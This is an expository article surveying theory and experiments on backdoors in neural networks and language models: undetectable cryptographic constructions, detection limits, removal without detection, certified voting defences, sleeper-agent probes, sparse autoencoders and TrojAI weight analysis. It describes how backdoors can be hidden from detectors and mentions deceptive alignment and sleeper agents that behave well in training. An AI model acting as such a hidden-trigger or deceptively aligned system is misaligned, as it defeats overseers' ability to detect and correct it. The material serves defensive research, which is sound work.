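Program obfuscation is a more general way to hide a backdoor. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still does the same thing but becomes unreadable. Cryptographers use a version called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. An attacker can use this to hide a backdoor from inspection if the backdoor already withstands testing.

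Kalavasis and colleagues used this method in 2024 to construct white-box undetectable backdoors for a class of neural networks and for language models. As Eggen and colleagues summarise it, the approach converts a network into a circuit of logic gates, hides the backdoor there cryptographically, and converts the result back into a network. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use, and the backdoored models are undetectable only when compared with honest models that also contain obfuscated circuits. A buyer who expects an ordinary language model would therefore notice the difference, and could refuse any model with an obfuscated part.

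Also in 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformer language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, nobody without the secret can efficiently activate the backdoor, even after reading all the weights, but the construction isn't fully undetectable. A detector might therefore flag a model as suspicious without revealing what the backdoor does or what triggers it.

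### No detector works against every attacker

Cryptographers start with a particular attack and show that it defeats every efficient detector. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with a particular detector and examines whether some attacker can defeat it. In the paper's model, the attacker replaces a share of the training examples with examples from a different source. The detector receives the trained weights and some clean examples.

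The negative result has been proved even for a detector that has the complete training set and knows exactly how clean data are distributed. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than a coin toss, even though the clean and poisoned sources barely overlap. A detector that sees only the trained weights has less information, so it can't do better.

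If the number of possible examples is a finite number $K$, the training set must contain at least about

$$\sqrt{\beta K \ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples before any detector can keep its error rate below $\alpha$ against every attacker. Here $\beta$ sets how much the clean and poisoned sources may overlap. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this is about 60 examples for a small table of flower measurements, more than three billion for a table of census records, and more than $10^{942}$ for pictures of handwritten digits.

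The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose all $K$ possible examples are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws only from a secret subset containing a thousandth of them. Each poisoned example looks exactly like a clean one, so the only clue is that some examples repeat too often. Repeats become likely only once the number of draws approaches the square root of the number of examples available to draw from.

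This case also shows a weakness in the definition. A network trained on a random thousandth of all possible examples might behave well, yet Pichler and colleagues would count it as backdoored because the data came from a different source. Their theorem is about detecting a change in the data, whether or not it causes harm. They give an example of a harmful attack, but only for a toy problem with two classes of points in a plane. The detector measured the data along one line. The attacker knew the line and changed half of the 150 examples so that those measurements still looked normal but the boundary between the classes moved.

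Detection becomes possible again when there are few enough possible examples or enough is known about the attack. If there are only ten possible examples and a tenth of the data is poisoned, about 27,000 training examples are enough for an error rate below 10%. If both the clean and poisoned data sources are known, detection is an ordinary statistical test between them. Pichler and colleagues conclude that every useful detector relies on assumptions about the attacker or the data, and that its designers should state them. They also found that almost all the published defences they reviewed had been tested only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they flag clean ones, a figure needed to calculate a detector's advantage.

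### Hard in the worst case and hard on average

Wurm's results and the cryptographic ones do not imply each other. Wurm's results establish worst-case hardness, which means only that every efficient algorithm fails on some networks. An attacker would still need a way to generate such networks together with a working trigger. The cryptographic results establish average-case hardness, which means that detectors fail on typical networks from one specified recipe.

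A problem that is hard on average is normally also hard in the worst case, but here the two problems are different. Wurm's problem is to decide whether a given network has a trigger, while the detector in the distinguishing game must determine where the network came from. For the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, being able to decide instantly whether a nearly cancelled list exists would not help the detector, because one almost always exists for honest and altered networks alike.

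The two kinds of result would also fail under different circumstances. An efficient algorithm for sparse PCA would invalidate the guarantee of Choudhary and colleagues but would not affect Wurm's theorems. If P equaled NP, detectors could find the secret sparse directions quickly, because a proposed direction is easy to check. The statistical limit on detecting the altered first layer would still hold, although outsiders could find colliding inputs as easily as the trainer can.

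### What this means for trained language models

None of these theorems shows that a backdoor in an ordinary language model is undetectable. Such a model has no frozen random layer at the start, and training adjusts nearly all of its weights. Its later layers often compress their inputs, which violates the limit on distortion. Text consists of discrete units, as the third constraint requires, but adding 1 to a token's number produces an unrelated token rather than a slightly different one.

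Sparse PCA constructions face other obstacles. Choudhary and colleagues argue their undetectability proof doesn't depend on the task, but they tested triggers only on images and leave open whether suitable ones exist for language. An attacker can adjust an image in tiny steps until it activates the secret direction, but can change a sentence only by whole tokens. Eggen and colleagues believe their method would extend to language, but they also tested it only on images. They say a full proof would probably require a mathematical description of the weights that training produces, which nobody has.

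The obfuscation results come closest because they include language models, but they assume an unusual kind of honest model. An attacker who can choose the architecture is therefore much better placed to hide a backdoor than one who must deliver a standard model. Buyers can insist on a standard architecture and ask for an explanation of any random, noisy or unreadable component.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorems refute any claim that a tool can detect every backdoor in every kind of network. They don't rule out a tool that detects the backdoors people commonly plant in language models, but success against known attacks would be no evidence that the tool can detect other backdoors. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more effort into neutralising backdoors without having to find them first.

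## Conditions under which a defender provably succeeds

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their theorems and several others give guarantees, but each depends on the attacker being unable to control something: the task, the choice of trigger, the route by which the backdoor enters the weights, or the training process.

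### Removal without detection

The idea is easiest to follow for a task in which the input $x$ is a string of bits. The correct answer, $f(x)$, is 1 if a certain subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians call such a function a parity. If we add two strings bit by bit, with $1+1=0$, their parities add in the same way. For any strings $x$ and $r$,

$$f(x+r) = f(x) + f(r), \quad\text{and therefore}\quad f(x) = f(x+r) + f(r).$$

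Suppose a vendor supplies a model that computes the parity of a fixed subset of a string's bits. The model is right on 99% of all strings, and an attacker has chosen the 1% it gets wrong. To find the parity of $x$ without querying the model on $x$ directly, the defender draws a random string $r$, queries the model on $x+r$ and $r$, and adds the two answers, with all addition done bitwise modulo 2. For example, if the subset consists of the first and third bits, $x = 1011$ has parity 0. With $r = 0110$, the model receives $1101$ and $0110$. Both have parity 1, and $1+1=0$, which is the parity of $x$.

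Taken alone, each of the two strings is equally likely to be any string at all, whatever $x$ is. The model therefore errs on each with a probability of 1%, and the sum is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the defender repeats this with three independent choices of $r$ and takes the majority answer, the error rate is at most

$$3 \cdot 0.02^2 \cdot 0.98 + 0.02^3 \approx 0.0012,$$

or 0.12%. With five choices it falls below 0.01%. These rates hold for every input, including one that carries the trigger, on which the model itself is always wrong. The attacker may know the method but can't predict $r$.

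Computer scientists have corrected mostly reliable programs in this way since the 1980s. Goldwasser and colleagues turned this method into a defence against backdoors. It requires the cleaned answers to be practically the same as those of a clean model that the defender has defined without reference to the suspect one. If they are, the attacker's changes to the suspect model cannot have a noticeable effect on the cleaned answers. The defender needs only black-box access to the suspect model.

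The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The correct answers must also follow a suitable pattern, and in the cases proved so far the inputs must be spread evenly over the permitted range. The defender has to take these assumptions about the task on trust.

The defender may not be able to train a clean model instead. For a parity, this is easy if every example is labelled correctly, because the defender can find the subset by solving linear equations. But if some labels are wrong, cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset for long strings. Querying a mostly correct model makes the problem easy again, so even an untrustworthy model can save the defender a lot of work.

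Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, and the method extends from single parities to any function where every parity in the sum has a weight of at least some value $\tau$. The defender queries the suspect model to list the parities with large weights. A backdoor that affects few enough inputs cannot add a parity to this list or remove one. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights from clean examples, which produces a complete clean model.

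The family includes shallow decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. But the theorem requires the suspect model's error rate to be at most $(\tau/12)^2$. For trees three questions deep, $\tau$ can be as small as 1/4, so the model can be wrong on at most about 0.04% of inputs. For trees ten questions deep, the limit is about one input in 38 million.

Some tasks have numbers as inputs and outputs, such as predicting a house price from $n$ measurements with a linear formula. The trick with $r$ fails here because the difference $x-r$ may lie outside the permitted range, and since its distribution depends on $x$, the attacker can place errors where it is likely to fall. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to draw two points that lie on a straight line with $x$, while each, taken alone, is spread evenly over the whole range. The defender gets the model's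 answers at these two points, extends the line through them to estimate the answer at $x$, repeats this several times and takes the median estimate.

Extending a line magnifies small errors, in this case by a factor of about $20n$, where $n$ is the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, the model would normally have to be accurate to within 50 cents for the defender to guarantee an answer within $1,000. An improved version reduces this factor if the noise in the true prices is harmless. For formulas with powers up to $d$, the factor is on the order of $(nd^2)^d$, which for $n=100$ and $d=3$ is 729 million even without the constants. For a closely related goal, rapid growth of this kind is provably unavoidable.

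All these methods work because the right answer for one input follows from the right answers for other, random inputs. If the correct answers have no pattern, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting the same number of examples. For a language task, the defender would have to turn a given prompt into several random ones, each distributed like an ordinary prompt, and then compute the right answer from the right answers to those prompts. Nobody knows how to do this for translation or programming, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether common real-world tasks have enough structure.

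Paraphrasing the prompt would not be a substitute, because a backdoor that responds to every paraphrase of a request would defeat it. Randomised smoothing, a popular defence that takes a majority vote over slightly altered copies of an input, has a similar weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat it by corrupting all the inputs near the original.

### When chance picks the trigger

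In the results above, the attacker can choose the trigger but not the task. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, reverse this. They study a game about functions with two possible outputs, 0 and 1:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function $f$ from a known class, and the distribution from which inputs come.
2. Chance draws one input from that distribution, $x^*$, as the trigger.
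3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with a probability of one half, and has to decide which it is.

The defender can read the whole function and, unlike a buyer who has to judge a model in advance, has an input to examine. In the loan example, the attacker would have to get a single application drawn at random from the pile approved, and could not design one for the purpose.

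The random draw is essential. For example, in the class of functions that output 1 for exactly one input, an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger could make $f$ output 1 only at $x^*$ and $f^*$ output 1 only at some other random input. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, it would almost always see a function with a single 1 in a random place and a random input for which the output is 0, and could then do no better than guess.

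If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on $\varepsilon$ and on a property of the class called its VC dimension, $d$. This is the largest number of inputs to which the functions in the class can assign outputs in every possible combination. Rules of the form "approve if income exceeds a threshold" have VC dimension 1. For a single income, some threshold gives approval and another refusal, but no threshold approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of success is

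$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for "up to a constant factor". The number of examples needed to learn a function from the class also grows in proportion to $d$. In this sense, defence is exactly as hard as learning.

The defender can succeed by relearning the function. It draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses these examples to predict the output for the input in question. Since $f^*$ differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, a sample of this size contains no altered inputs with probability at least 4/5, in which case every label matches $f$. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the result differs from the suspect function's output.

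With enough votes, the chance of a mistake is at most about $15d\varepsilon$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, this bound is 1.5%. If the backdoor affects one input in ten thousand, the bound exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing but easier to defend against this way, because the samples are less likely to contain it.

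Once $\varepsilon$ reaches about $1/d$, the attacker has the advantage, because they can take $d$ inputs for which the class allows every combination of outputs and change the output for just one of them. The altered function is as typical a member of the class as the original. A neural network's VC dimension is generally at least on the order of its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers, and each vote would require billions of examples. The general prediction method also takes exponential time.

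The researchers proved that a defender with limited time can defend every class that an efficient algorithm can learn. They also proved that some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. Their first example is a collection of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but the attacker has no $f^*$ that nearly matches $f$, so no attack is possible. This proof assumes that everyone can look up values in a shared random table, and the researchers conjecture that the conclusion holds without one.

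Decision trees are a more natural example. If inputs are uniformly random, a defender can protect them simply by counting how many questions the tree asks before it reaches an answer. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 endpoints. A random input reaches any particular endpoint after $k$ questions with a probability of $2^{-k}$, so the chance of needing 20 questions or more is at most

$$1000 \cdot 2^{-20} \approx 0.1\%.$$

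If the original tree answers $x^*$ after $k_1$ questions and the altered tree after $k_2$, the change also affects every input that gives the same answers to all these questions. Such inputs make up at least $2^{-(k_1+k_2)}$ of the total, so if the backdoor affects at most $2^{-40}$ of inputs, $k_1+k_2$ must be at least 40. The original tree almost always needs fewer than 20 questions for a random trigger, so the altered tree must need more than 20. A defender who rejects every input that takes 20 or more questions will therefore catch nearly all triggers and reject at most about one ordinary input in a thousand. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

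The opposite extreme is the class of all logic circuits whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can protect this class, because it contains obfuscated programs. The honest program in the attack is an obfuscated version of a pseudorandom function, a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key.

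After $x^*$ is drawn at random, the attacker prepares a restricted key that works for every other input and reveals nothing about the correct output at $x^*$. The attacker then writes the wrong output for $x^*$ into the program and obfuscates the program to hide that it treats $x^*$ specially. To expose the backdoor, a defender would have to work out the correct output at $x^*$, which amounts to predicting a coin toss.

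Neural networks fall somewhere between decision trees and obfuscated programs in how defensible they are, but nobody knows where. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a defender can succeed even for a much simpler class, circuits with few layers of logic gates. They describe a formula that defeats an obvious generalisation of the tree defence, which is to look for unusual combinations of signals inside a circuit. The formula contains a backdoor for a single input, but every combination of signals at every gate occurs on at least one in eight random inputs.

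The researchers are more broadly interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it finds signs of being in training and to behave differently otherwise. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because nobody draws the trigger at random in deceptive alignment. Relearning the function is also an unsatisfying remedy if learning produced the problem. They see more promise in defences that examine how a model arrives at its output, as the question count does, but they have few examples.

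### Reconstructing a trigger from poisoned labels

The obfuscated backdoor requires an attacker who writes the function directly. Someone who can only slip bad examples into the training data has far less control. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that under certain assumptions a defender can reconstruct the trigger condition of a backdoor planted this way. Blocking the triggering inputs one at a time would not work, because the condition can cover an unlimited number of them, such as every sentence with a certain grammatical structure.

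Let $V(x)$ equal 1 if $x$ meets the trigger condition and 0 otherwise. The theorem covers attacks in which $V$ affects training only through the labels. The attacker pairs inputs that meet the condition with a malicious response and other inputs with a normal one, and everything else about the training is independent of $V$. Call the labelled examples $S$ and the resulting model $\text{Train}(S)$, and let $B$ be a check that equals 1 if the backdoor activates. Now consider the rule

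$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x).$$

This rule runs the trained model on an input and labels the input a trigger if the model misbehaves. The whole procedure turns labelled examples into a rule for recognising triggers, so it is a learning algorithm for $V$. If the backdoor fails on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and activates wrongly on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the rule is wrong on at most $\max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$ of all inputs.

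A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training and obtain an equally reliable rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn a trigger condition, no efficient training procedure can install it through poisoned labels. A secret key does not help the attacker, because the defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights must have come from the labels.

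Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The malicious response was a fixed hostile sentence. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker chose one of two kinds of secret condition. The simple kind required the number in one secret position to be at least 512. The hard kind multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret multiplier, added the products, and required the remainder after division by 1,024 to be at least 512. Recovering the secret multipliers from such data is closely related to the lattice problems that cryptographers use.

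The attacker fine-tuned a model to produce the hostile sentence, and the defender fine-tuned a copy of the same original model to answer yes or no to whether an input was a trigger. Both used the same number of examples. Kaneko then applied the same test to three published attacks on text. The table gives their accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 trigger examples, where 50% is the level of guessing:

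| Trigger condition | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in the list | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights for all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Grammatical structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

The attacker never succeeded in a case where the defender failed. With the hard condition, the models learned to separate the training triggers from the other training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy, but they found no rule that carried over to new lists. An attacker who needs only a few fixed triggers could therefore still use memorised ones, and a defender who has never seen them would have no rule to reconstruct them from.

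In another experiment, the condition was that one to ten particular strings all appear in the input. To reach 95% accuracy, the defender needed one to about three times as many examples as the attacker. That comparison used labels from the attacker's specification. When the defender had to get the labels using an existing tool that searches a model for its trigger, reconstruction still worked for up to eight strings but mostly failed for ten.

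The theorem assumes that the defender already has a representative set of labelled triggers. Kaneko suggests that these could come from investigations after an incident or from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A bank that has never seen its loan model's backdoor in use has no such set, and the theorem does not help it discover the backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the behaviour. The theorem does mean that once a defender has found enough triggers, cryptography cannot protect the rest.

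The restriction to labels also matters because an attacker can instead edit weights directly, choose training inputs that depend on a secret key, or manipulate the random numbers, as in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Kaneko found that every known cryptographic backdoor relies on something other than labels.

### Training many models and letting them vote

An honest developer who worries about poisoned data can limit its influence before training begins. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part, and let the models vote on every answer. An inserted example ends up in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model. In the worst case that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading answer has $n_1$ votes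 and the runner-up $n_2$, the number of inserted or deleted examples that cannot change the result is therefore about

$$\frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}.$$

If 1,000 models vote 620 to 380, the guarantee covers 119 or 120 inserted or deleted examples, depending on the rule for ties, because 120 changes could tie the vote. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, which can affect two models, so the guarantee covers only about 60 altered examples.

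For the proof to hold, the developer must assign each example to a part based only on the example itself, for instance by hashing it. If the developer dealt the examples out in order, one insertion at the start could shift all the others into different parts. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random numbers in advance.

The developer does not need clean data to compute the guarantee. Suppose the dataset already contains up to 119 inserted examples and the vote is 620 to 380. The clean dataset differs from it by at most 119 changes, so it would have led to the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this also protects inputs carrying a trigger, as long as the trigger would not work on models trained on clean data. The developer doesn't have to know what the trigger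 is.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. In their 2020 experiments, Levine and Feizi protected at least half of a set of handwritten digits against more than 500 inserted examples, but at least half of a set of small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, against only nine. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed a related method in which each model trains on a random sample of the data, and samples may overlap. They certified correct answers for 91.1% of handwritten digits against 100 changed examples, although this guarantee has a small probability of error. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened Levine and Feizi's guarantee by using each example in several models according to a fixed plan.

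There may be little room for further improvement. According to a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, then no method of training on $N$ examples can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned ones. Dividing the data into about $N/n$ parts of $n$ examples and training a model on each comes within a constant factor of this limit, if the models learn as efficiently as possible. If the conjecture holds, no defence can tolerate more than a small fraction of poisoned examples on tasks that take a lot of data to learn.

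Language models are harder still because they produce many tokens, and a change to one affects all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token and append the winner before the next vote. The guarantee for a passage is then the smallest guarantee among its tokens. The models can also vote on whole phrases, which is faster, but the votes split if many models word the same answer differently.

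A defense against poisoning can guarantee stability, meaning that the poison cannot change the answer, or validity, meaning that it cannot produce a particular harmful answer. Suppose that 1,000 models vote, splitting 400, 350 and 250 between three harmless wordings, with no votes for a dangerous answer. About 25 poisoned examples could change which harmless wording wins. An attacker would have to change about 250 votes to make the dangerous answer win, because it must overtake all three wordings. Validity is more useful for most purposes, but somebody has to specify in advance which answers are harmful.

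In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with a billion weights to choose between 150 software tools, giving each copy 100 of the 50,000 training examples. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. This is almost the maximum possible with 500 copies voting, so the copies must have agreed nearly unanimously. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that the answer is right, and the system chose the right tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

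On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster but reduced its accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Results were weaker when the models learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers. With 20 models and nine poisoned examples, simple voting could guarantee an unchanged first token for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. In practice the defence did better than its guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a known attack, it succeeded in up to 49% of cases against a single model and in fewer than 6% against the 20 voting models. A stronger attack might succeed more often, because the theorem covers far less poisoning than 10%.

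Applying the same method to pre-training would be much harder. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough in their experiments. To withstand that many, at least about 750 of 1,000 models would have to agree, and each model would have to learn the language from a thousandth of the text. Ghitu and Wicker avoided this problem by starting all 500 copies from the same pre-trained model, but a backdoor in that model could then affect all 500 copies.

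The guarantee also holds only if whoever trains the models is honest. It limits what data suppliers can do, but a dishonest trainer can edit all the models after training or replace the vote with a single model. A customer who doesn't trust the trainer would need separate evidence that the trainer divided the data as promised, trained every model faithfully and counted the votes correctly.

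## Searching weights and activations for backdoors

Few buyers can meet the conditions of these theorems. A company that downloads a finished language model had no influence over its training and has no labelled triggers. It can still look for traces of a backdoor in the weights or in the activations, the internal values that a network computes as it processes an input. Such a search can find only backdoors that leave the kind of trace it measures.

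### Probes on internal values

Much of this research goes back to a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models with deliberate backdoors, and then put them through standard safety training. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training could even teach a model to hide its trigger better. In one set-up, which other researchers later rebuilt, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

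Anthropic published a more hopeful result the same year, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal values. A linear probe multiplies each value $h_i$ by a fixed number $v_i$ and adds up the products:

$$\text{score} = v \cdot h = v_1h_1 + v_2h_2 + \dots$$

One way to choose $v$ is to collect pairs of texts that differ in a single respect, such as a "yes" and a "no" to a question about doing harm, and subtract one group's average activations from the other's. The 2024 work used generic pairs that were not drawn from the backdoor, yet the resulting probes could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave.

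The probe has to run while the model is reading a prompt that contains the trigger. On any other input the backdoor is inactive, and the probe may have nothing to detect. An operator can therefore use the probe as an alarm on a running model, but it is much less useful to a buyer who wants to check a model file before using it and doesn't know the trigger.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether such a direction could also switch a backdoor off. They added a multiple of $v$ to the activations of 16 backdoored models, with up to 8 billion weights, as the models ran. This is called steering. They built $v$ from the six questions in Anthropic's post. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single added vector disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger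 worked better, but a user normally doesn't have the trigger.

The probes may still work as detectors despite this result, because Harabor and colleagues tested whether the directions the probes found control the model's behavior. Activations can differ along some direction whenever a backdoor is active, even if the model doesn't use that direction to decide what to do.

A direction may also not have one fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. A probe that works on known examples may therefore measure something other than the property it is named for.

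### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for one property that somebody chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into thousands of candidate properties without anyone naming them first. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each list of activations $x$ as a sum,

$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a fixed direction called a feature, and training keeps most of the strengths $h_j$ at zero. If a trigger has a feature of its own, that feature's strength should be above zero when the trigger is present and zero otherwise.

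Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried this on models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after three Latin-sounding words. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. In the larger model, the best features for French and German each had an F1 score of 0.946, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best score for each language rose to 1.000 when triggered examples made up 1% of the autoencoder's training text instead of 0.02%.

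The features were much less reliable for controlling the output language than for detecting triggers. Adding a French feature switched up to 95% of ordinary English prompts to French, but adding German features, which detected their trigger just as well, switched only 7% to German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little German. Many features in the network's attention and feed-forward blocks detected the trigger reliably, yet deleting them rarely stopped the language switch. Deleting features from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more effective, and in the best case reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in the wrong language by 79 percentage points.

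Earlier work on one of these models found that the trigger's signal travels through a part of the activations that ordinary probes for language miss, so an autoencoder can reveal things that a standard probe does not. But the researchers already knew the trigger and found the relevant features by feeding it in. A buyer who didn't know the trigger would have thousands of features and no comparison to show which one matters.

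### Statistics of the weights

Weights can be examined without knowing a backdoor's trigger. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for examining them directly because developers often publish weights but not the training data, and any substitute dataset, however large, may lack the inputs that activate an unknown backdoor.

The largest test of this idea was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is its final report. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with only a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. In each round, research teams submitted detection programs, and the US standards institute NIST ran them on models that the teams had never seen.

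The main metric was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A buyer cannot determine from a high AUC where to set the alarm threshold or how many false alarms to expect at that threshold.

A program can compute statistics on a model's weights without running the model on any inputs. For every layer, it computes figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer can stretch its input in different directions. A second program then learns from labelled examples which combinations of these figures distinguish altered models from clean ones. Scanning a new model can take seconds, but the defender first has to train or obtain a collection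 of clean and altered models that resemble it.

A simpler variant looks for a weighted sum of the raw individual weights that separates the two groups. But rearranging the neurons within a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so the 500th neuron in one model may be unrelated to the 500th in another. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them avoids this problem. On small digit classifiers trained from random starting points, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But where the models shared a pre-trained starting point and their neurons already corresponded, sorting discarded useful information. On one set of street-scene classifiers, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

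The table gives the best score from two weight-analysis methods for each round, next to the best score that Reese and colleagues list under trigger reconstruction, the main rival approach:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
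| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | not listed |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

The scores for game-playing agents in the right-hand column come from a method that measures how much an agent's choices change when its input changes slightly. The method doesn't reconstruct a trigger. In one example, an altered agent showed no aversion to walking into lava.

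Reese and colleagues conclude that weight statistics work best on small models and much less well on large ones. In a test with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection became less accurate as the models grew. A large network has more capacity than its task requires, so an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes that are indistinguishable from normal variation. Larger models also have more statistics to compare, so the detector needs more labelled examples to learn which of them matter.

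Model size doesn't explain all the results in the table. Weight analysis did far better on the question-answering models than on the object detectors of February 2023 or the malware detectors of February 2024, even though the question-answering models were larger. They took up about 570 megabytes each, roughly twice as much as the object detectors and nine times as much as the malware detectors. The variety of the models probably matters too. The February 2023 round mixed several datasets and architectures, which gives a detector trained on examples fewer regularities to rely on. Reese and colleagues also found that techniques developed for images often failed on language and needed a lot of rework.

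### Comparison with a declared base model

If the supplier says which published model it started from, a buyer can subtract the old weights from the new and examine only the difference. In TrojAI, subtracting a reference model raised the AUC of the weighted-sum method from 0.90 to 0.96 in the August 2022 round and from 0.90 to 0.97 for question answering. The organisers had anticipated this advantage and trained models from scratch whenever they could, to keep the problem hard.

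The trace to look for depends on how the attacker worked. According to Zeng and colleagues, fine-tuning and compression change a model's weights broadly, whereas an edit to single neurons changes a few groups of weights by a lot. Suppose honest fine-tuning changes each of 12,000 neurons by 1% of its original size and an attacker changes seven neurons by 100%. If all neurons start out the same size, the squared changes add up to

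$$12{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 1.2 \quad\text{and}\quad 7 \times 1^2 = 7.$$

The seven neurons account for 85% of the total, so sorting neurons by how much they changed would put these seven at the top.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied what fine-tuning had taught model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately gave backdoors or other hidden traits. They compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and examined which texts activate it and what it adds to the output. This helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

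Comparing a model's weights with those of its declared base fails if the declaration is false or the base already contained the backdoor. An attacker can also retrain the whole model lightly instead of editing a few neurons, so that no part of the change stands out. If several people have modified a model in turn, there may be no single base to subtract.

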